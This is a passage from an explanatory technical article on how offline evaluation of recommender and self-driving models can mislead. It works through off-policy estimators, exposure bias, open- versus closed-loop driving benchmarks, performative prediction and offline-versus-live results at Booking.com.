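The estimate is less precise than a live test because it comes almost entirely from the 80 clicks on B. Its 95% interval is about ±1.6 points, compared with ±0.5 if the shop had run the new policy on 10,000 visits. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes choosing the old system's probabilities in advance to minimise the expected squared error of later estimates. If the shop had shown each item half the time, the interval would have been about ±0.7 points.

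### Where the weights fail

The log has no data on items the old system never showed. Suppose the new policy gives A 10% of showings, B 80%, and a new item C the remaining 10%. The log has no clicks on C, so the estimate is 6.9% however good C is. If C earns 10 clicks per hundred showings, the true rate is 7.9%. In a large catalogue, the old system may never have shown most items. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) notes that a logging policy can cover only a small fraction of a very large set of options, which can bias the method substantially.

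Lists make the gap wider, because there are about 10³⁰ ways to arrange ten items chosen from a thousand, and a log will contain almost none of them. Large services often use no randomness, because random choices among so many items are inefficient and risky (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*). If the old system always used one order and the new policy would use it 10% of the time, inverse propensity scoring counts the rewards from that 10% and treats the rewards from the other 90% as zero.

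Tanaka and colleagues propose a way round this for outcomes that follow a click, such as purchases. Even in a fixed list, people sometimes click on the third item. The team weights each outcome by the probability of a click on the item under the new policy, divided by the probability under the old one. In their toy example, the probabilities for the third item are 48% and 20%, so each purchase from it counts 2.4 times. The method is unbiased if the expected value of a purchase after a click does not depend on the neighbouring items, and if the click probabilities are right. But the team has to estimate those probabilities, including for positions in which an item has never appeared.

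**Very large weights.** If the old system had shown B only ten times in 10,000 visits, each click on B would have a weight of 900 and add nine points to the estimate. There is a 45% chance that B would get no clicks, which would make the estimate 0.5%. One click would make it 9.5%, and two would make it 18.5%. The method is still unbiased, since the estimates average 7.7% across all possible logs, but no single log could produce an estimate close to that.

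Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in simulated logs, where they knew every probability exactly. When the old policy rarely showed what the target required, the effective sample size was 5.3% of the log. The weighted estimates of how categories differ had an average error of 0.052, compared with 0.021 for a cruder method that only subtracts each user's average. With five times as many showings per user, the weighted estimates' error fell by about half.

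**Unrecorded probabilities.** Many logs store what the system showed but not the probability of showing it. If the shop wrongly believes that B had a 20% chance, B's weight halves to 4.5, A's rises to 1/8, and the estimate for the new policy drops to 4.2%. That is below the 5.3% the old system achieved, so the shop would reject a better policy.

An offline estimate can also be wrong when something missing from the log affects both what the system shows and what visitors click. Suppose that, instead of picking at random, the old system used a signal that the log does not store to recognise 10% of visitors as fans of B, and showed B to them and A to everyone else. Fans click on B 8% of the time and other visitors 3%, while all visitors click on A 5% of the time. The log would look the same as before, and the estimate for a policy that showed B to 90% of all visitors would again be 7.7%. The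 policy's actual click rate would be about 3.7%, which is worse than the old system's.

*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) examines this case for teams that learn the probabilities from the log. It shows with synthetic data that the resulting estimates can be severely biased without existing diagnostics detecting it. The team also cannot calculate a correction, because the size of the bias depends on the true probabilities, which the team does not have.

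Random recommendations avoid the hidden-cause problem because they don't depend on anything about the visitor. Zhang and colleagues used nine days of random insertions to estimate a correction for each content category, then applied the corrections to the next eight days of ordinary logs. The average error in the category means fell from 0.185 to 0.025. Collecting the random data meant showing people some videos that they mostly skipped.

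### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

Random variation in what the old system showed also affects the estimate. Suppose it showed B 1,050 times instead of 1,000 and got 84 clicks, and showed A 8,950 times and got 448 clicks. Inverse propensity scoring then gives 8.1%, because the log contains too many heavily weighted cases. If every showing had led to a click, the estimate would be 104%, which is impossible.

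The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂ = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ).

The self-normalized estimator gives 7.7% in this case and can never exceed 100%. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) proposed it in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* for training systems on logs, after identifying a severe problem with the usual estimator. Its estimates usually vary less from log to log, but they have a small bias that disappears as the log grows. It does not solve the problem of missing items. With item C in the new policy, it gives 7.7% instead of 6.9%, because it in effect assumes that C performs like the average of the others.

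Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that another adjustment is at least as good when the log is large enough. It subtracts a constant β from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

V̂ = β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − β).

Self-normalising amounts to setting β to the new policy's own value, while the best β is Cov(w, wr)/Var(w). In the two-item example, the best β is 8.0%, close enough to the new policy's value of 7.7% that the two methods are almost equally precise. Using the best β can have a large advantage when the policies differ a lot, but Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalising a convenient default for very small logs.

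A different approach is to build a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of showing each item, and average its predictions over what the new policy would show. This is the direct method. It needs no probabilities, but any systematic error in the model goes straight into the estimate. The doubly robust estimator, which Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied to this problem, starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct its mistakes:

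V̂ = (1/n) Σ [Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))].

Suppose the shop's model correctly predicts 5% for A but wrongly predicts 6% for B. The direct method gives 5.9%. The log contains 20 more clicks on B than the model predicted, and each has a weight of 9, so the correction adds 20 × 9/10,000 = 1.8 points, for a total of 7.7%. The next table adds the earlier mistake about B's probability.

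| Click model | Probabilities | Direct method | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 7.7% | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 5.9% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5.9% | 4.2% | 6.8% |

The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the estimated logging probabilities are correct. When both are wrong, Dudík and colleagues show that its bias is the average product of the two errors, which is often smaller than either error alone. In their tests on nine public datasets, the doubly robust estimates varied less than inverse propensity scoring and had far less bias than the direct method. The conditions were favourable because they had set the logging probabilities themselves. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) concludes that the method virtually always improves on inverse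 propensity scoring.

In exchange, the team has to build a second model, and the estimate still varies more than the direct method's. For items missing from the log, the estimate relies entirely on the model's prediction. Hidden causes remain a problem, because a model fitted to the log would also predict that everyone clicks on B 8% of the time. In the two-item example, both variants narrow the interval only from about ±1.6 points to ±1.5. Most of the uncertainty there is about whether individual visitors clicked on B, and better average predictions do not remove it.

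### How missing ratings can reverse a ranking

The same correction works for ratings. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested it on data in which they knew every rating. They used a model to fill in the missing ratings in a small MovieLens dataset and adjusted the results to a realistic spread of stars. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings, as if users had chosen what to rate. Four- and five-star ratings were the most likely to appear, and each star below four divided that chance by four.

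Two of the predictors they scored had deliberate flaws. One predicted five stars for some films that deserved one star, and the other predicted five stars for the same number of films that deserved four. The table shows the average error in stars.

| Predictor's flaw | True error | Error on revealed ratings | With inverse propensity scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-star ratings predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
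| Some four-star ratings predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The first predictor is four times worse than the second, but the ordinary test makes it look about 16 times better. The first predictor's mistakes are all on one-star ratings, which users in this simulation rarely enter.

The weights in this table were calculated from the true probabilities. When Schnabel and colleagues estimated the probabilities instead, the weighted estimates were no worse than the ordinary ones in any of their tests. They also used weights in training. On randomly chosen songs from the Yahoo study, this cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller set of coat ratings, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. Calculating the Yahoo weights required a small sample of ratings of randomly chosen songs, and most services do not have such a sample.

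### What a MovieLens score measures

Many of the experiments described so far use ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, argue that a model's score on these data partly reflects how the site collects ratings. A new user first assigns points to groups of films. The site then offers a personalised list of mostly well-known titles, and the user must rate 15 films to gain full access. After that, the site's recommender fills each new page with films to rate, based on the ratings so far.

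Fan and colleagues examined 4.2 million ratings by 24,812 users from 2015 to 2018. Of these users, 49% entered all their ratings in a single day and 86% within five days. They were recalling films they had already seen, perhaps over many years, so the order of their ratings depended much more on the order in which the site suggested titles than on the order in which they had watched them. They also were not deciding whether a film was worth an evening or the price of a ticket, which is what a film service wants to predict.

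To see how much models depend on this order, Fan and colleagues shuffled each user's training ratings but not the test ratings. The share of test cases with the right film in the top ten fell by 42% for SASRec, 48% for TiSASRec (a version that also uses the time between ratings) and 52% for Caser, another sequence model. Volodkevich and colleagues found a far smaller effect when they shuffled only ratings with equal timestamps.

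Shuffling would also hurt a sequence model on data with a real viewing order, so the drop alone does not show that the models had learned the site's behaviour, though the timing of the ratings makes this likely. Fan and colleagues ran no live trial, so they cannot say how much worse the models would do elsewhere. They conclude that MovieLens results are useful for checking that an implementation works but not strong evidence that a model is effective.

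### Whether ordinary tests agree with fuller data

Researchers can check an easy measurement by comparing it with a more laborious measurement of the same thing, and agreement between the two is called convergent validity. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) applied this check to 45 recommendation models, some of which they trained in several ways. They ranked the results twice, first using an ordinary split of a sparse log and then using a dense set of answers, which covers many items that users would not have chosen for themselves.

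For MovieLens, the dense answers came from 51 active users, who said how interested they were in watching films that several algorithms had suggested. For KuaiRec, a dataset from the short-video app Kuaishou, they came from 1,411 users who had been shown nearly all of 3,327 videos. Parajuli and colleagues also varied the ordinary test by changing the length of the recommendation list, the rating that counts as a success, and whether models rank all items or a sample of 1,000.

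| Dataset | Configurations ranked | Kendall correlation between the rankings | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, films of strong interest in the top 10 | 97 | 0.17 to 0.29 | 36% to 42% |
| MovieLens, best result for any dense target | 97 | 0.43 | 29% |
| KuaiRec, all designs and targets | 123 | −0.59 to −0.17 | 59% to 80% |

The last column again assumes no ties. Agreement on MovieLens was weak, and on KuaiRec the ordinary test ranked most pairs of models in the wrong order under every design. On MovieLens, ranking a sample of 1,000 films weighted by popularity gave the best agreement for short lists, but ranking all films was better for long ones.

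The models that did best on the dense data fell furthest in the ordinary tests. On MovieLens, BiasedSVD, which predicts the rating a user would give, ranked first on the dense data. It ranked 40th, apparently out of the 45 models, in the ordinary test that agreed best with the dense ranking. On KuaiRec, a version of the same model won the dense test but scored almost zero in the ordinary one.

Exposure bias could explain this. A model that ranks videos by how much a person would enjoy them may fill its list with videos the app never showed that person, and the ordinary test counts these as failures. Always recommending item B fails in the same way. However, Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and they mention other possible causes. The KuaiRec data have no usable time order, so they had to split them at random, and they treated the share of a video watched as if it were a rating.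 The MovieLens answers come from few people and cover films that algorithms had already selected. Stated interest also differs from watching, so even the dense ranking is only a better approximation of deployed performance.

### Ordinary tests as a cheap filter

Ordinary offline tests can be defended without claiming that they are accurate. Fan and colleagues quote a guide in which Gunawardana and colleagues describe the goal as discarding unsuitable approaches, leaving a small set of candidates for live trials. Parajuli and colleagues likewise describe offline evaluation as the first step in industry. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* cites a count in which more than 70% of published studies rely on offline evaluation. Live trials cost more and expose real people to a system that may be worse.

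The evidence partly supports this defence. On MovieLens, the agreement for films of strong interest was positive under every design. Three versions of a model called fsSLIM came directly after BiasedSVD in the dense ranking and took the top three places in the ordinary test. Models trained on which items people interacted with, rather than on their ratings, generally held similar positions in both rankings. A filter is therefore safer for comparing candidates of the same type, because exposure bias is likely to affect them in similar ways. It can also catch faults, since a personalised model that cannot beat a list of current bestsellers on the old system's log may well contain a bug.

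But a filter can remove good candidates, which then never reach the live trial. If the ranks are out of 45, keeping the top half would have discarded the two best models on MovieLens and the three best on KuaiRec. A team can reduce this risk by running live trials of one or two candidates that work differently from the old system, even if they score poorly offline. If it has recorded the old system's probabilities, it can also use them to compute weighted scores for every candidate before discarding any.

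## Models whose actions change what they meet next

A wrong guess from a next-location model usually doesn't change where the person goes, but a model that steers a car affects its own next input. If it steers slightly too far left, the next camera image is taken from too far left. The target distribution therefore depends on the model. Recommenders have a slower version of the same problem, because their suggestions influence what people watch, and developers then train the next version on that viewing data.

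### How small driving errors compound

Developers often train driving models by imitation learning. They record an expert driver and train the model to choose the same action in the same situation. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues explain in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) that if the expert always drove near the centre of the road, the recordings contain no examples of how to return from the edge. A small steering error takes the car to a position that is rare in the recordings, where the model is likely to make a larger error, which takes the car further still. Importance weights cannot correct for this covariate shift where the recordings contain no examples of the positions the car reaches.

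Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the model disagrees with the expert at a rate of e in the situations the expert reached. The chance that it departs from the expert's path at some point is at most Te. After that, its error rate on the recordings says nothing about how it will do, so the task could cost up to T more than it would have cost the expert. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

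T × Te = T²e.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, a 99% score on the recordings suggests about one mistake per task. But the bound is 100, the highest cost the task allows, so the score guarantees nothing at this length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach such costs. For example, a model that always errs on the first of 100 steps, and only there, has an error rate of 1%, but it fails the whole task if nothing can undo that error.

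Most tasks produce fewer mistakes than the bound allows. In an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, and is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. When it must use its own previous output instead, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), also trains the model on situations it reaches itself. The model first learns from the expert's recordings. It then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labeled situations to the data, retrain the model on all of it, and repeat.

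If the resulting model disagrees with the expert at a rate of e in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1. If a mistake can add 10 to the total cost, u is 10 and so is the bound. If even the expert could not recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²e again.

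The e in this second bound is a different quantity from the error rate on the expert's recordings, and it is harder to measure because someone has to let each new version of the model drive and then label the situations it reaches.

### Open-loop scores and driving quality

A test on recordings is an open-loop evaluation, because the next situation stays the same whatever the model proposes. In a closed-loop evaluation the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it meets next.

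Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared open-loop and closed-loop measures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained 45 models that differed in the amount of training data, the depth of the network and other respects, and tested each at 11 points during training. The open-loop measure was the error in the steering angle on recorded drives. The closed-loop measure was the share of 25 trips the model completed in a town and weather absent from the training data.

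| Recorded test data | Error measure | Correlation with trips completed (ignoring the sign) |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera | Wrong direction (left, straight or right) | 0.65 |
| Front camera, with disturbed steering | Squared error | 0.54 |
| Front and two side cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |

These correlations cover only the half of the results with the lowest open-loop error. Excluding the other half probably weakened the correlations, but a team choosing which model to launch is also comparing good candidates.

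The largest improvement came from test data that included views away from the expert's path. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees after turning off course. The recordings with disturbed steering also contained recoveries. Adding up errors over consecutive steps did not help, which is surprising because a lasting error in one direction takes a car off the road.

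Codevilla and colleagues also examined two models with similar average steering error. One crashed in every trial, while the other completed most of its trips. The model that crashed made a brief but large error in a turn, which hardly affects an average over hours of driving.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that a model that drives better can have a worse open-loop score. They trained their models at Waymo, a self-driving car company, on about 60 days of human driving. One model only imitated the drivers. The full model also learned from examples in which the researchers had pushed the car's path off course, and it was penalized for collisions and for leaving the road. In a random half of its training examples, they did not reward it for matching the human driver.

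In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, the plain imitator's planned paths were closer to the human's than the full model's were. In simulation, the plain imitator hit a parked car in about half of 20 trials, compared with 10% for the full model. When the car started off-centre on a curve, the plain imitator never recovered and the full model always did. Both did well in simple tests such as stopping at red lights. The full model still made mistakes when it came up fast behind a slow car. Its advantage, which the open-loop test missed, was mainly in situations where ordinary human driving gives little guidance.

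Open-loop tests can also give a model a good score for copying what the driver was already doing. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a model that receives the car's recent motion as an input and learns to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. Its predictions are right on the recordings, where the human has begun to brake, but when the model drives, nobody begins to brake and the car never stops. They reduced this risk by hiding the past motion in half of the training examples.

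Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe an extreme case from a study by Li and colleagues, in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road. The paper also reports that Dauner and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful correlation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop driving quality on nuPlan, a benchmark for planning a car's path. The method that ranked first in the open-loop part of the 2023 nuPlan challenge did poorly in closed loop.

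### Newer open-loop scores

Instead of measuring distance from the human's path, the NAVSIM benchmark checks whether a plan for the next four seconds is safe and makes progress. Its original score is

collision × road × (5 × margin + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12.

The first two factors fall to zero if the plan causes a collision or leaves the road. "Margin" refers to the time left before a possible collision. The test is still open-loop, because the model makes one plan from a recorded situation and other vehicles follow their recorded paths.

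Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published results with driving scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. The driving score multiplies the share of a route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

Across the seven methods with results for plain trajectory error, there was no clear correlation between that error and the driving score. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-lowest driving score, though TCP had both the highest error and the lowest driving score. Across the eight methods with NAVSIM results, the rank correlation between NAVSIM score and driving score was 0.90. Only three of the 28 possible pairs of methods were in opposite orders, and two of those pairs included SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop.

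| Method | NAVSIM score | Collision | Road | Margin | Progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |

Wang, Jiang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive is too cautious, so it earns a high NAVSIM score by avoiding every risk but is penalized in closed loop for driving slowly. Their data do not support this well. On all four measures, including progress, SafeDrive scored higher than the two methods that overtook it in closed loop. They also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these results reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. Excess caution might still matter on longer drives, but the cause of the reversal remains unknown.

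Some of the disagreement could be noise, since a single model's driving score varies by about five points between runs. The methods also differ in their cameras, networks and training data.

The correlation of 0.90 is less reassuring for a team choosing among strong candidates, because much of it comes from three weaker methods that ranked last in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five, the rank correlation is 0.60, with three of ten pairs reversed, though five methods are too few for a precise figure. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note that open-loop error has been a better guide within a single family of models. A Waymo team found that both open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed regular curves as it increased data and computing power, but this relationship did not hold across different designs.

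### Why leading models fail at turns

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models with high NAVSIM scores could make an ordinary right-angle turn. The test used 269 turns selected from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct scenes from real driving recordings. The table shows the share of turns passed by each of the four released models that also have a score on NAVSIM's second version.

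| Driver | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Replay of the human's drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The four models rank in exactly the opposite order on AlpaSim to their order on NAVSIM. However, the differences between the lowest three are within the margin of error, and garage's developers had used AlpaSim themselves, which weakens the reversal as evidence. The low pass rates are harder to dismiss, because the same four models produced acceptable plans 86% to 95% of the time on NAVSIM's own examples of turns, even under a stricter rule.

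Those examples are easier than a whole turn. In about half of them, the car is already turning and the models just continue the motion. Every NAVSIM plan also starts on or near the human driver's path. Gao and colleagues measured how the starting position affects garage. Inside junctions, its plans strayed more than the permitted distance from the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames when they started from positions the human had reached, and in 12% when they started from positions garage had reached by its own driving.

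They then tested which errors cause a failed turn. Rotating the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction, in the direction each model was vulnerable to, made three models fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. They also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than 2°. This made 36 of the turns succeed, whereas rotating by the same amount in a random direction made only three succeed. A real car could not apply this correction because it uses the human's path, but the result is good evidence that small heading errors caused many of the failures.

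Models recover more easily on straight roads than on turns. On Odyssey, three of the released models and one that Gao and colleagues trained passed 87% to 91% of straight stretches, but only 33% to 56% of turns. A model that often fails on turns could therefore still get a high average score on a benchmark made up mostly of straight roads.

Training a model on situations it had reached itself helped, as the theory predicts. Gao and colleagues started with an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Further training on human recordings raised this to 51%, and a DAgger stage in AlpaSim raised it to 76%. The model also improved on the other two simulators, where it had not trained. Leaving out the examples from situations the model had reached itself lowered its pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the simulator.

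Artificial disturbances were a poor substitute. The model given extra training on examples in which the researchers pushed the car off course recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without those examples. But it was no better at turns it drove without a push, and its HUGSIM pass rate was 17 percentage points lower. A team that tested only recovery from pushes would have missed that lower pass rate.

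### The limits of driving simulators

WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another, so it is hard to say how often it would manage a turn on the road. Closed-loop tests include the effects of the model's own errors, but the simulator itself differs from real driving.

Other road users are one source of difference. In AlpaSim, surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements, so they often rear-end a cautious car that a real driver would have slowed down for. HUGSIM inserts extra vehicles and steers some of them into the tested car's path. A replay of the human's drive, which cannot react, scored 0.88 in scenarios without the extra vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them.

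The software that turns a plan into steering and braking also affects the results. When Gao and colleagues replaced this controller on Odyssey with one like AlpaSim's, their model passed half as many turns. Developers may also adapt a model to one simulator's peculiarities. The developers of five of the seven models in the study had used one of the simulators for training or reporting results. Those five models passed an average of 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two.

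An overall score can hide such weaknesses. WA-JEPA and garage both scored 0.46 overall on HUGSIM, although WA-JEPA passed 68% of its turns and garage 51%. Gao and colleagues recommend reporting success separately for each manoeuvre. A team should also test its model in a simulator it did not use during development, and then run supervised trials on real roads. Bansal and colleagues put their full model in a real car and report that it behaved as it had in simulation, but their evidence is a set of videos, which cannot establish a failure rate.

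### Predictions that change the outcome

A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is at high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. A traffic forecast can instead make the predicted outcome less likely, because drivers who hear that a road will be clear may fill it.

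A numerical version of their simplest example shows how this affects an offline estimate. Suppose people finish a certain kind of film 70% of the time, and a film service's model correctly predicts 70%. The service then promotes films with high predictions, which raises the real rate by 2.5 points for every ten points the prediction is above 50%. People now finish these films 75% of the time. For the traffic forecast, suppose a road is clear 70% of the time and the forecast has an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. Once drivers respond to the forecast, the road is clear only 65% of the time.

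Both models have a mean squared error of 0.21 on the historical data. In use, the traffic model's error rises to 0.23 and the film model's falls to 0.19. The film model looks better than it did offline, even though its prediction is now five points too low, because outcomes closer to certain are easier to predict.

Developers usually respond by retraining on the new data. The film model then predicts 75%, which leads to more promotion and a real rate of 76.25%. After further rounds, the prediction and the real rate both settle at about 76.7%. The traffic model's prediction falls to 65%, rises to 66.25%, and settles at 66%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that has settled in this way performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data its own use produces.

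A model can be stable without having the lowest possible error. The stable film model has a squared error of 0.179. If the service predicted 90% instead, promotion would raise the real rate to 80%. The forecast would be ten points too high, but the error would fall to 0.17 because the higher forecast would change people's behaviour more. Low error after launch is therefore only partial evidence that a model describes its users accurately.

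Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if small changes to the model have sufficiently small effects on the data and the loss function meets certain conditions. Otherwise it can fail to settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can make it settle even when the model's influence is strong. In one of Hardt's examples, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If s is the part of watch time that does not depend on the prediction, β the influence of each predicted minute and δ the strength of the penalty, retraining changes the prediction f as follows:

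new f = (s + β × old f) / (1 + δ).

The predictions settle when β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Suppose s is two minutes and β is 1.5. Without a penalty, predictions that start at zero go to 2, 5 and 9.5 minutes and keep growing. With δ = 1, they settle at four minutes.

However, people then watch for 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 minutes, twice the prediction. The penalty ranks the videos correctly by quality if prominence helps all of them equally, but it does not make the predicted times accurate. If prominence helps some videos more than others, the ranking can also be wrong.

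Once a model is stable, data from last month's users can be a fair test of how the same model will do next month, provided nothing else changes. The same data may not be a fair test of a replacement model, because the replacement would change people's behaviour differently.

### Simulated feedback in recommendation

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), Krauth, Dean and colleagues studied these feedback effects with simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They compared eleven recommenders in six environments, most of them with 1,000 users and 1,700 items. In the main experiments, each recommender first trained on 100,000 ratings. It then repeatedly recommended items, received ratings for them, and retrained on all its data, until it had 200,000 ratings.

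Two standard offline measures, rating error and ranking quality, predicted the average rating of the recommended items in all six environments. But among recommenders that already had good offline scores, further improvement in those scores made little difference to the ratings users gave.

The exceptions show that offline measures can miss how recommendations change users' preferences. In one environment, users came to like a topic more each time they received an item about it, but grew bored if they saw it too often. A recommender that gave everyone the most popular items had almost the same offline ranking quality as random recommendations, but earned much higher ratings in use. It had pushed users towards particular topics, and average liking for two of them rose from about 3 to above 4.5 out of 5. When Krauth and colleagues kept preferences fixed, the popular items did no better than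 random ones, so the higher ratings came from changing what people liked. Whether that counts as better service depends on the goal.

Another recommender, AutoRec, at first performed barely better than random but soon matched the best ones after learning from ratings of its own recommendations. A short live trial would have underestimated it.

The amount of initial data also affected the comparison. A method called Bayes MF was the strongest when it started with 100,000 ratings. With only 1,000, it improved quickly at first but ended below a related method, SGD MF. Adding some random recommendations made both methods better at predicting ratings across the whole catalogue, but users gave higher ratings only to Bayes MF's recommendations. Krauth and colleagues ran this experiment only once, so the differences may partly reflect chance.

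Offline and online results generally agreed well, but this is probably a best case. Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings at random, which removed the exposure bias found in real logs. The eleven recommenders also included a random one and an "oracle" with access to the true ratings, and such extremes make a high correlation more likely. Real users may also respond in ways that none of the six environments include. Krauth and colleagues therefore treat a poor result in simulation as strong evidence against a recommender, but do not treat a good result as proof that it will work in practice.

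## How far offline gains carry over to live recommendation systems

To find out how users respond to a new recommender, a service has to show them its recommendations, usually in an A/B test. The service randomly assigns users to the old or new system, runs both at the same time, and compares outcomes such as purchases or viewing time.

Randomly assigning users to the two systems gives both groups the same mix of newcomers and regulars, apart from chance differences, and both groups are measured in the same season. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the change of system caused the difference. Each system is also measured under the effects of its own recommendations, so the test measures deployed performance directly for as long as it runs.

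Such tests need a lot of users. Suppose 2% of a shop's visitors buy something, and the team hopes a new recommender will raise this to 2.02%, a relative gain of 1%. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

visitors, where p is the purchase rate and d the difference to detect. Here that is 7.8 million visitors per group, and an effect half as large would need four times as many. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) adds that live experiments can take weeks.

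Interleaving, another kind of live comparison, mixes two rankings into one list and counts how many items people buy from each. *How Well Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (2023) describes an Amazon study that compared 114 pairs of product rankings this way, over billions of searches. Interleaving can show which ranking does better, but it does not measure how much the shop would sell with each, because nobody sees either ranking alone.

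### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

One of the best-known comparisons of offline and live gains comes from the travel site Booking.com. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) plots 23 pairs of models, each made up of a model that had proved its value in an earlier live trial and a newer version. One axis shows the relative change in the offline score, and the other shows the relative change, during a randomised trial, in a business measure such as the share of visitors who book.

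The offline score for models that sort cases into two classes was the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The score for models that rank items was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct item in first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on. *Surprise*, Data Science Central's summary of the study, reports that most but not all of the new models had better offline scores than the old ones.

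The correlation between offline gain and business gain was −0.1. With 23 comparisons, the 90% interval from a standard formula is roughly −0.44 to 0.26, which is evidence against a strong positive correlation but not a weak one. Noise in the live trials would also have pulled the correlation towards zero. For instance, if half the variation in measured business gains were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.35.

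Bernardi and colleagues suggest four reasons why a better model may bring no gain, and distribution shift is not needed for most of them.

After years of improvement, a better prediction may add no value to the business. This saturation can happen even if the source and target distributions are identical.

When two models rarely give different results, a live trial that includes everyone needs more traffic to detect a gain, which is a problem of statistical precision rather than distribution shift. Motohashi's (2019) slides on the Booking.com study, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, give an example in which the old model is right 80% of the time. The new model corrects half of the old model's errors but makes new errors on 5% of cases. Its accuracy is 85%, but the two models give different results in only 15% of cases. If the trial includes everyone, the other 85% dilute the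 effect, and the trial needs about 6.7 times as much traffic as one that counts only the cases where the models disagree. Booking.com designs its trials to count only those cases.

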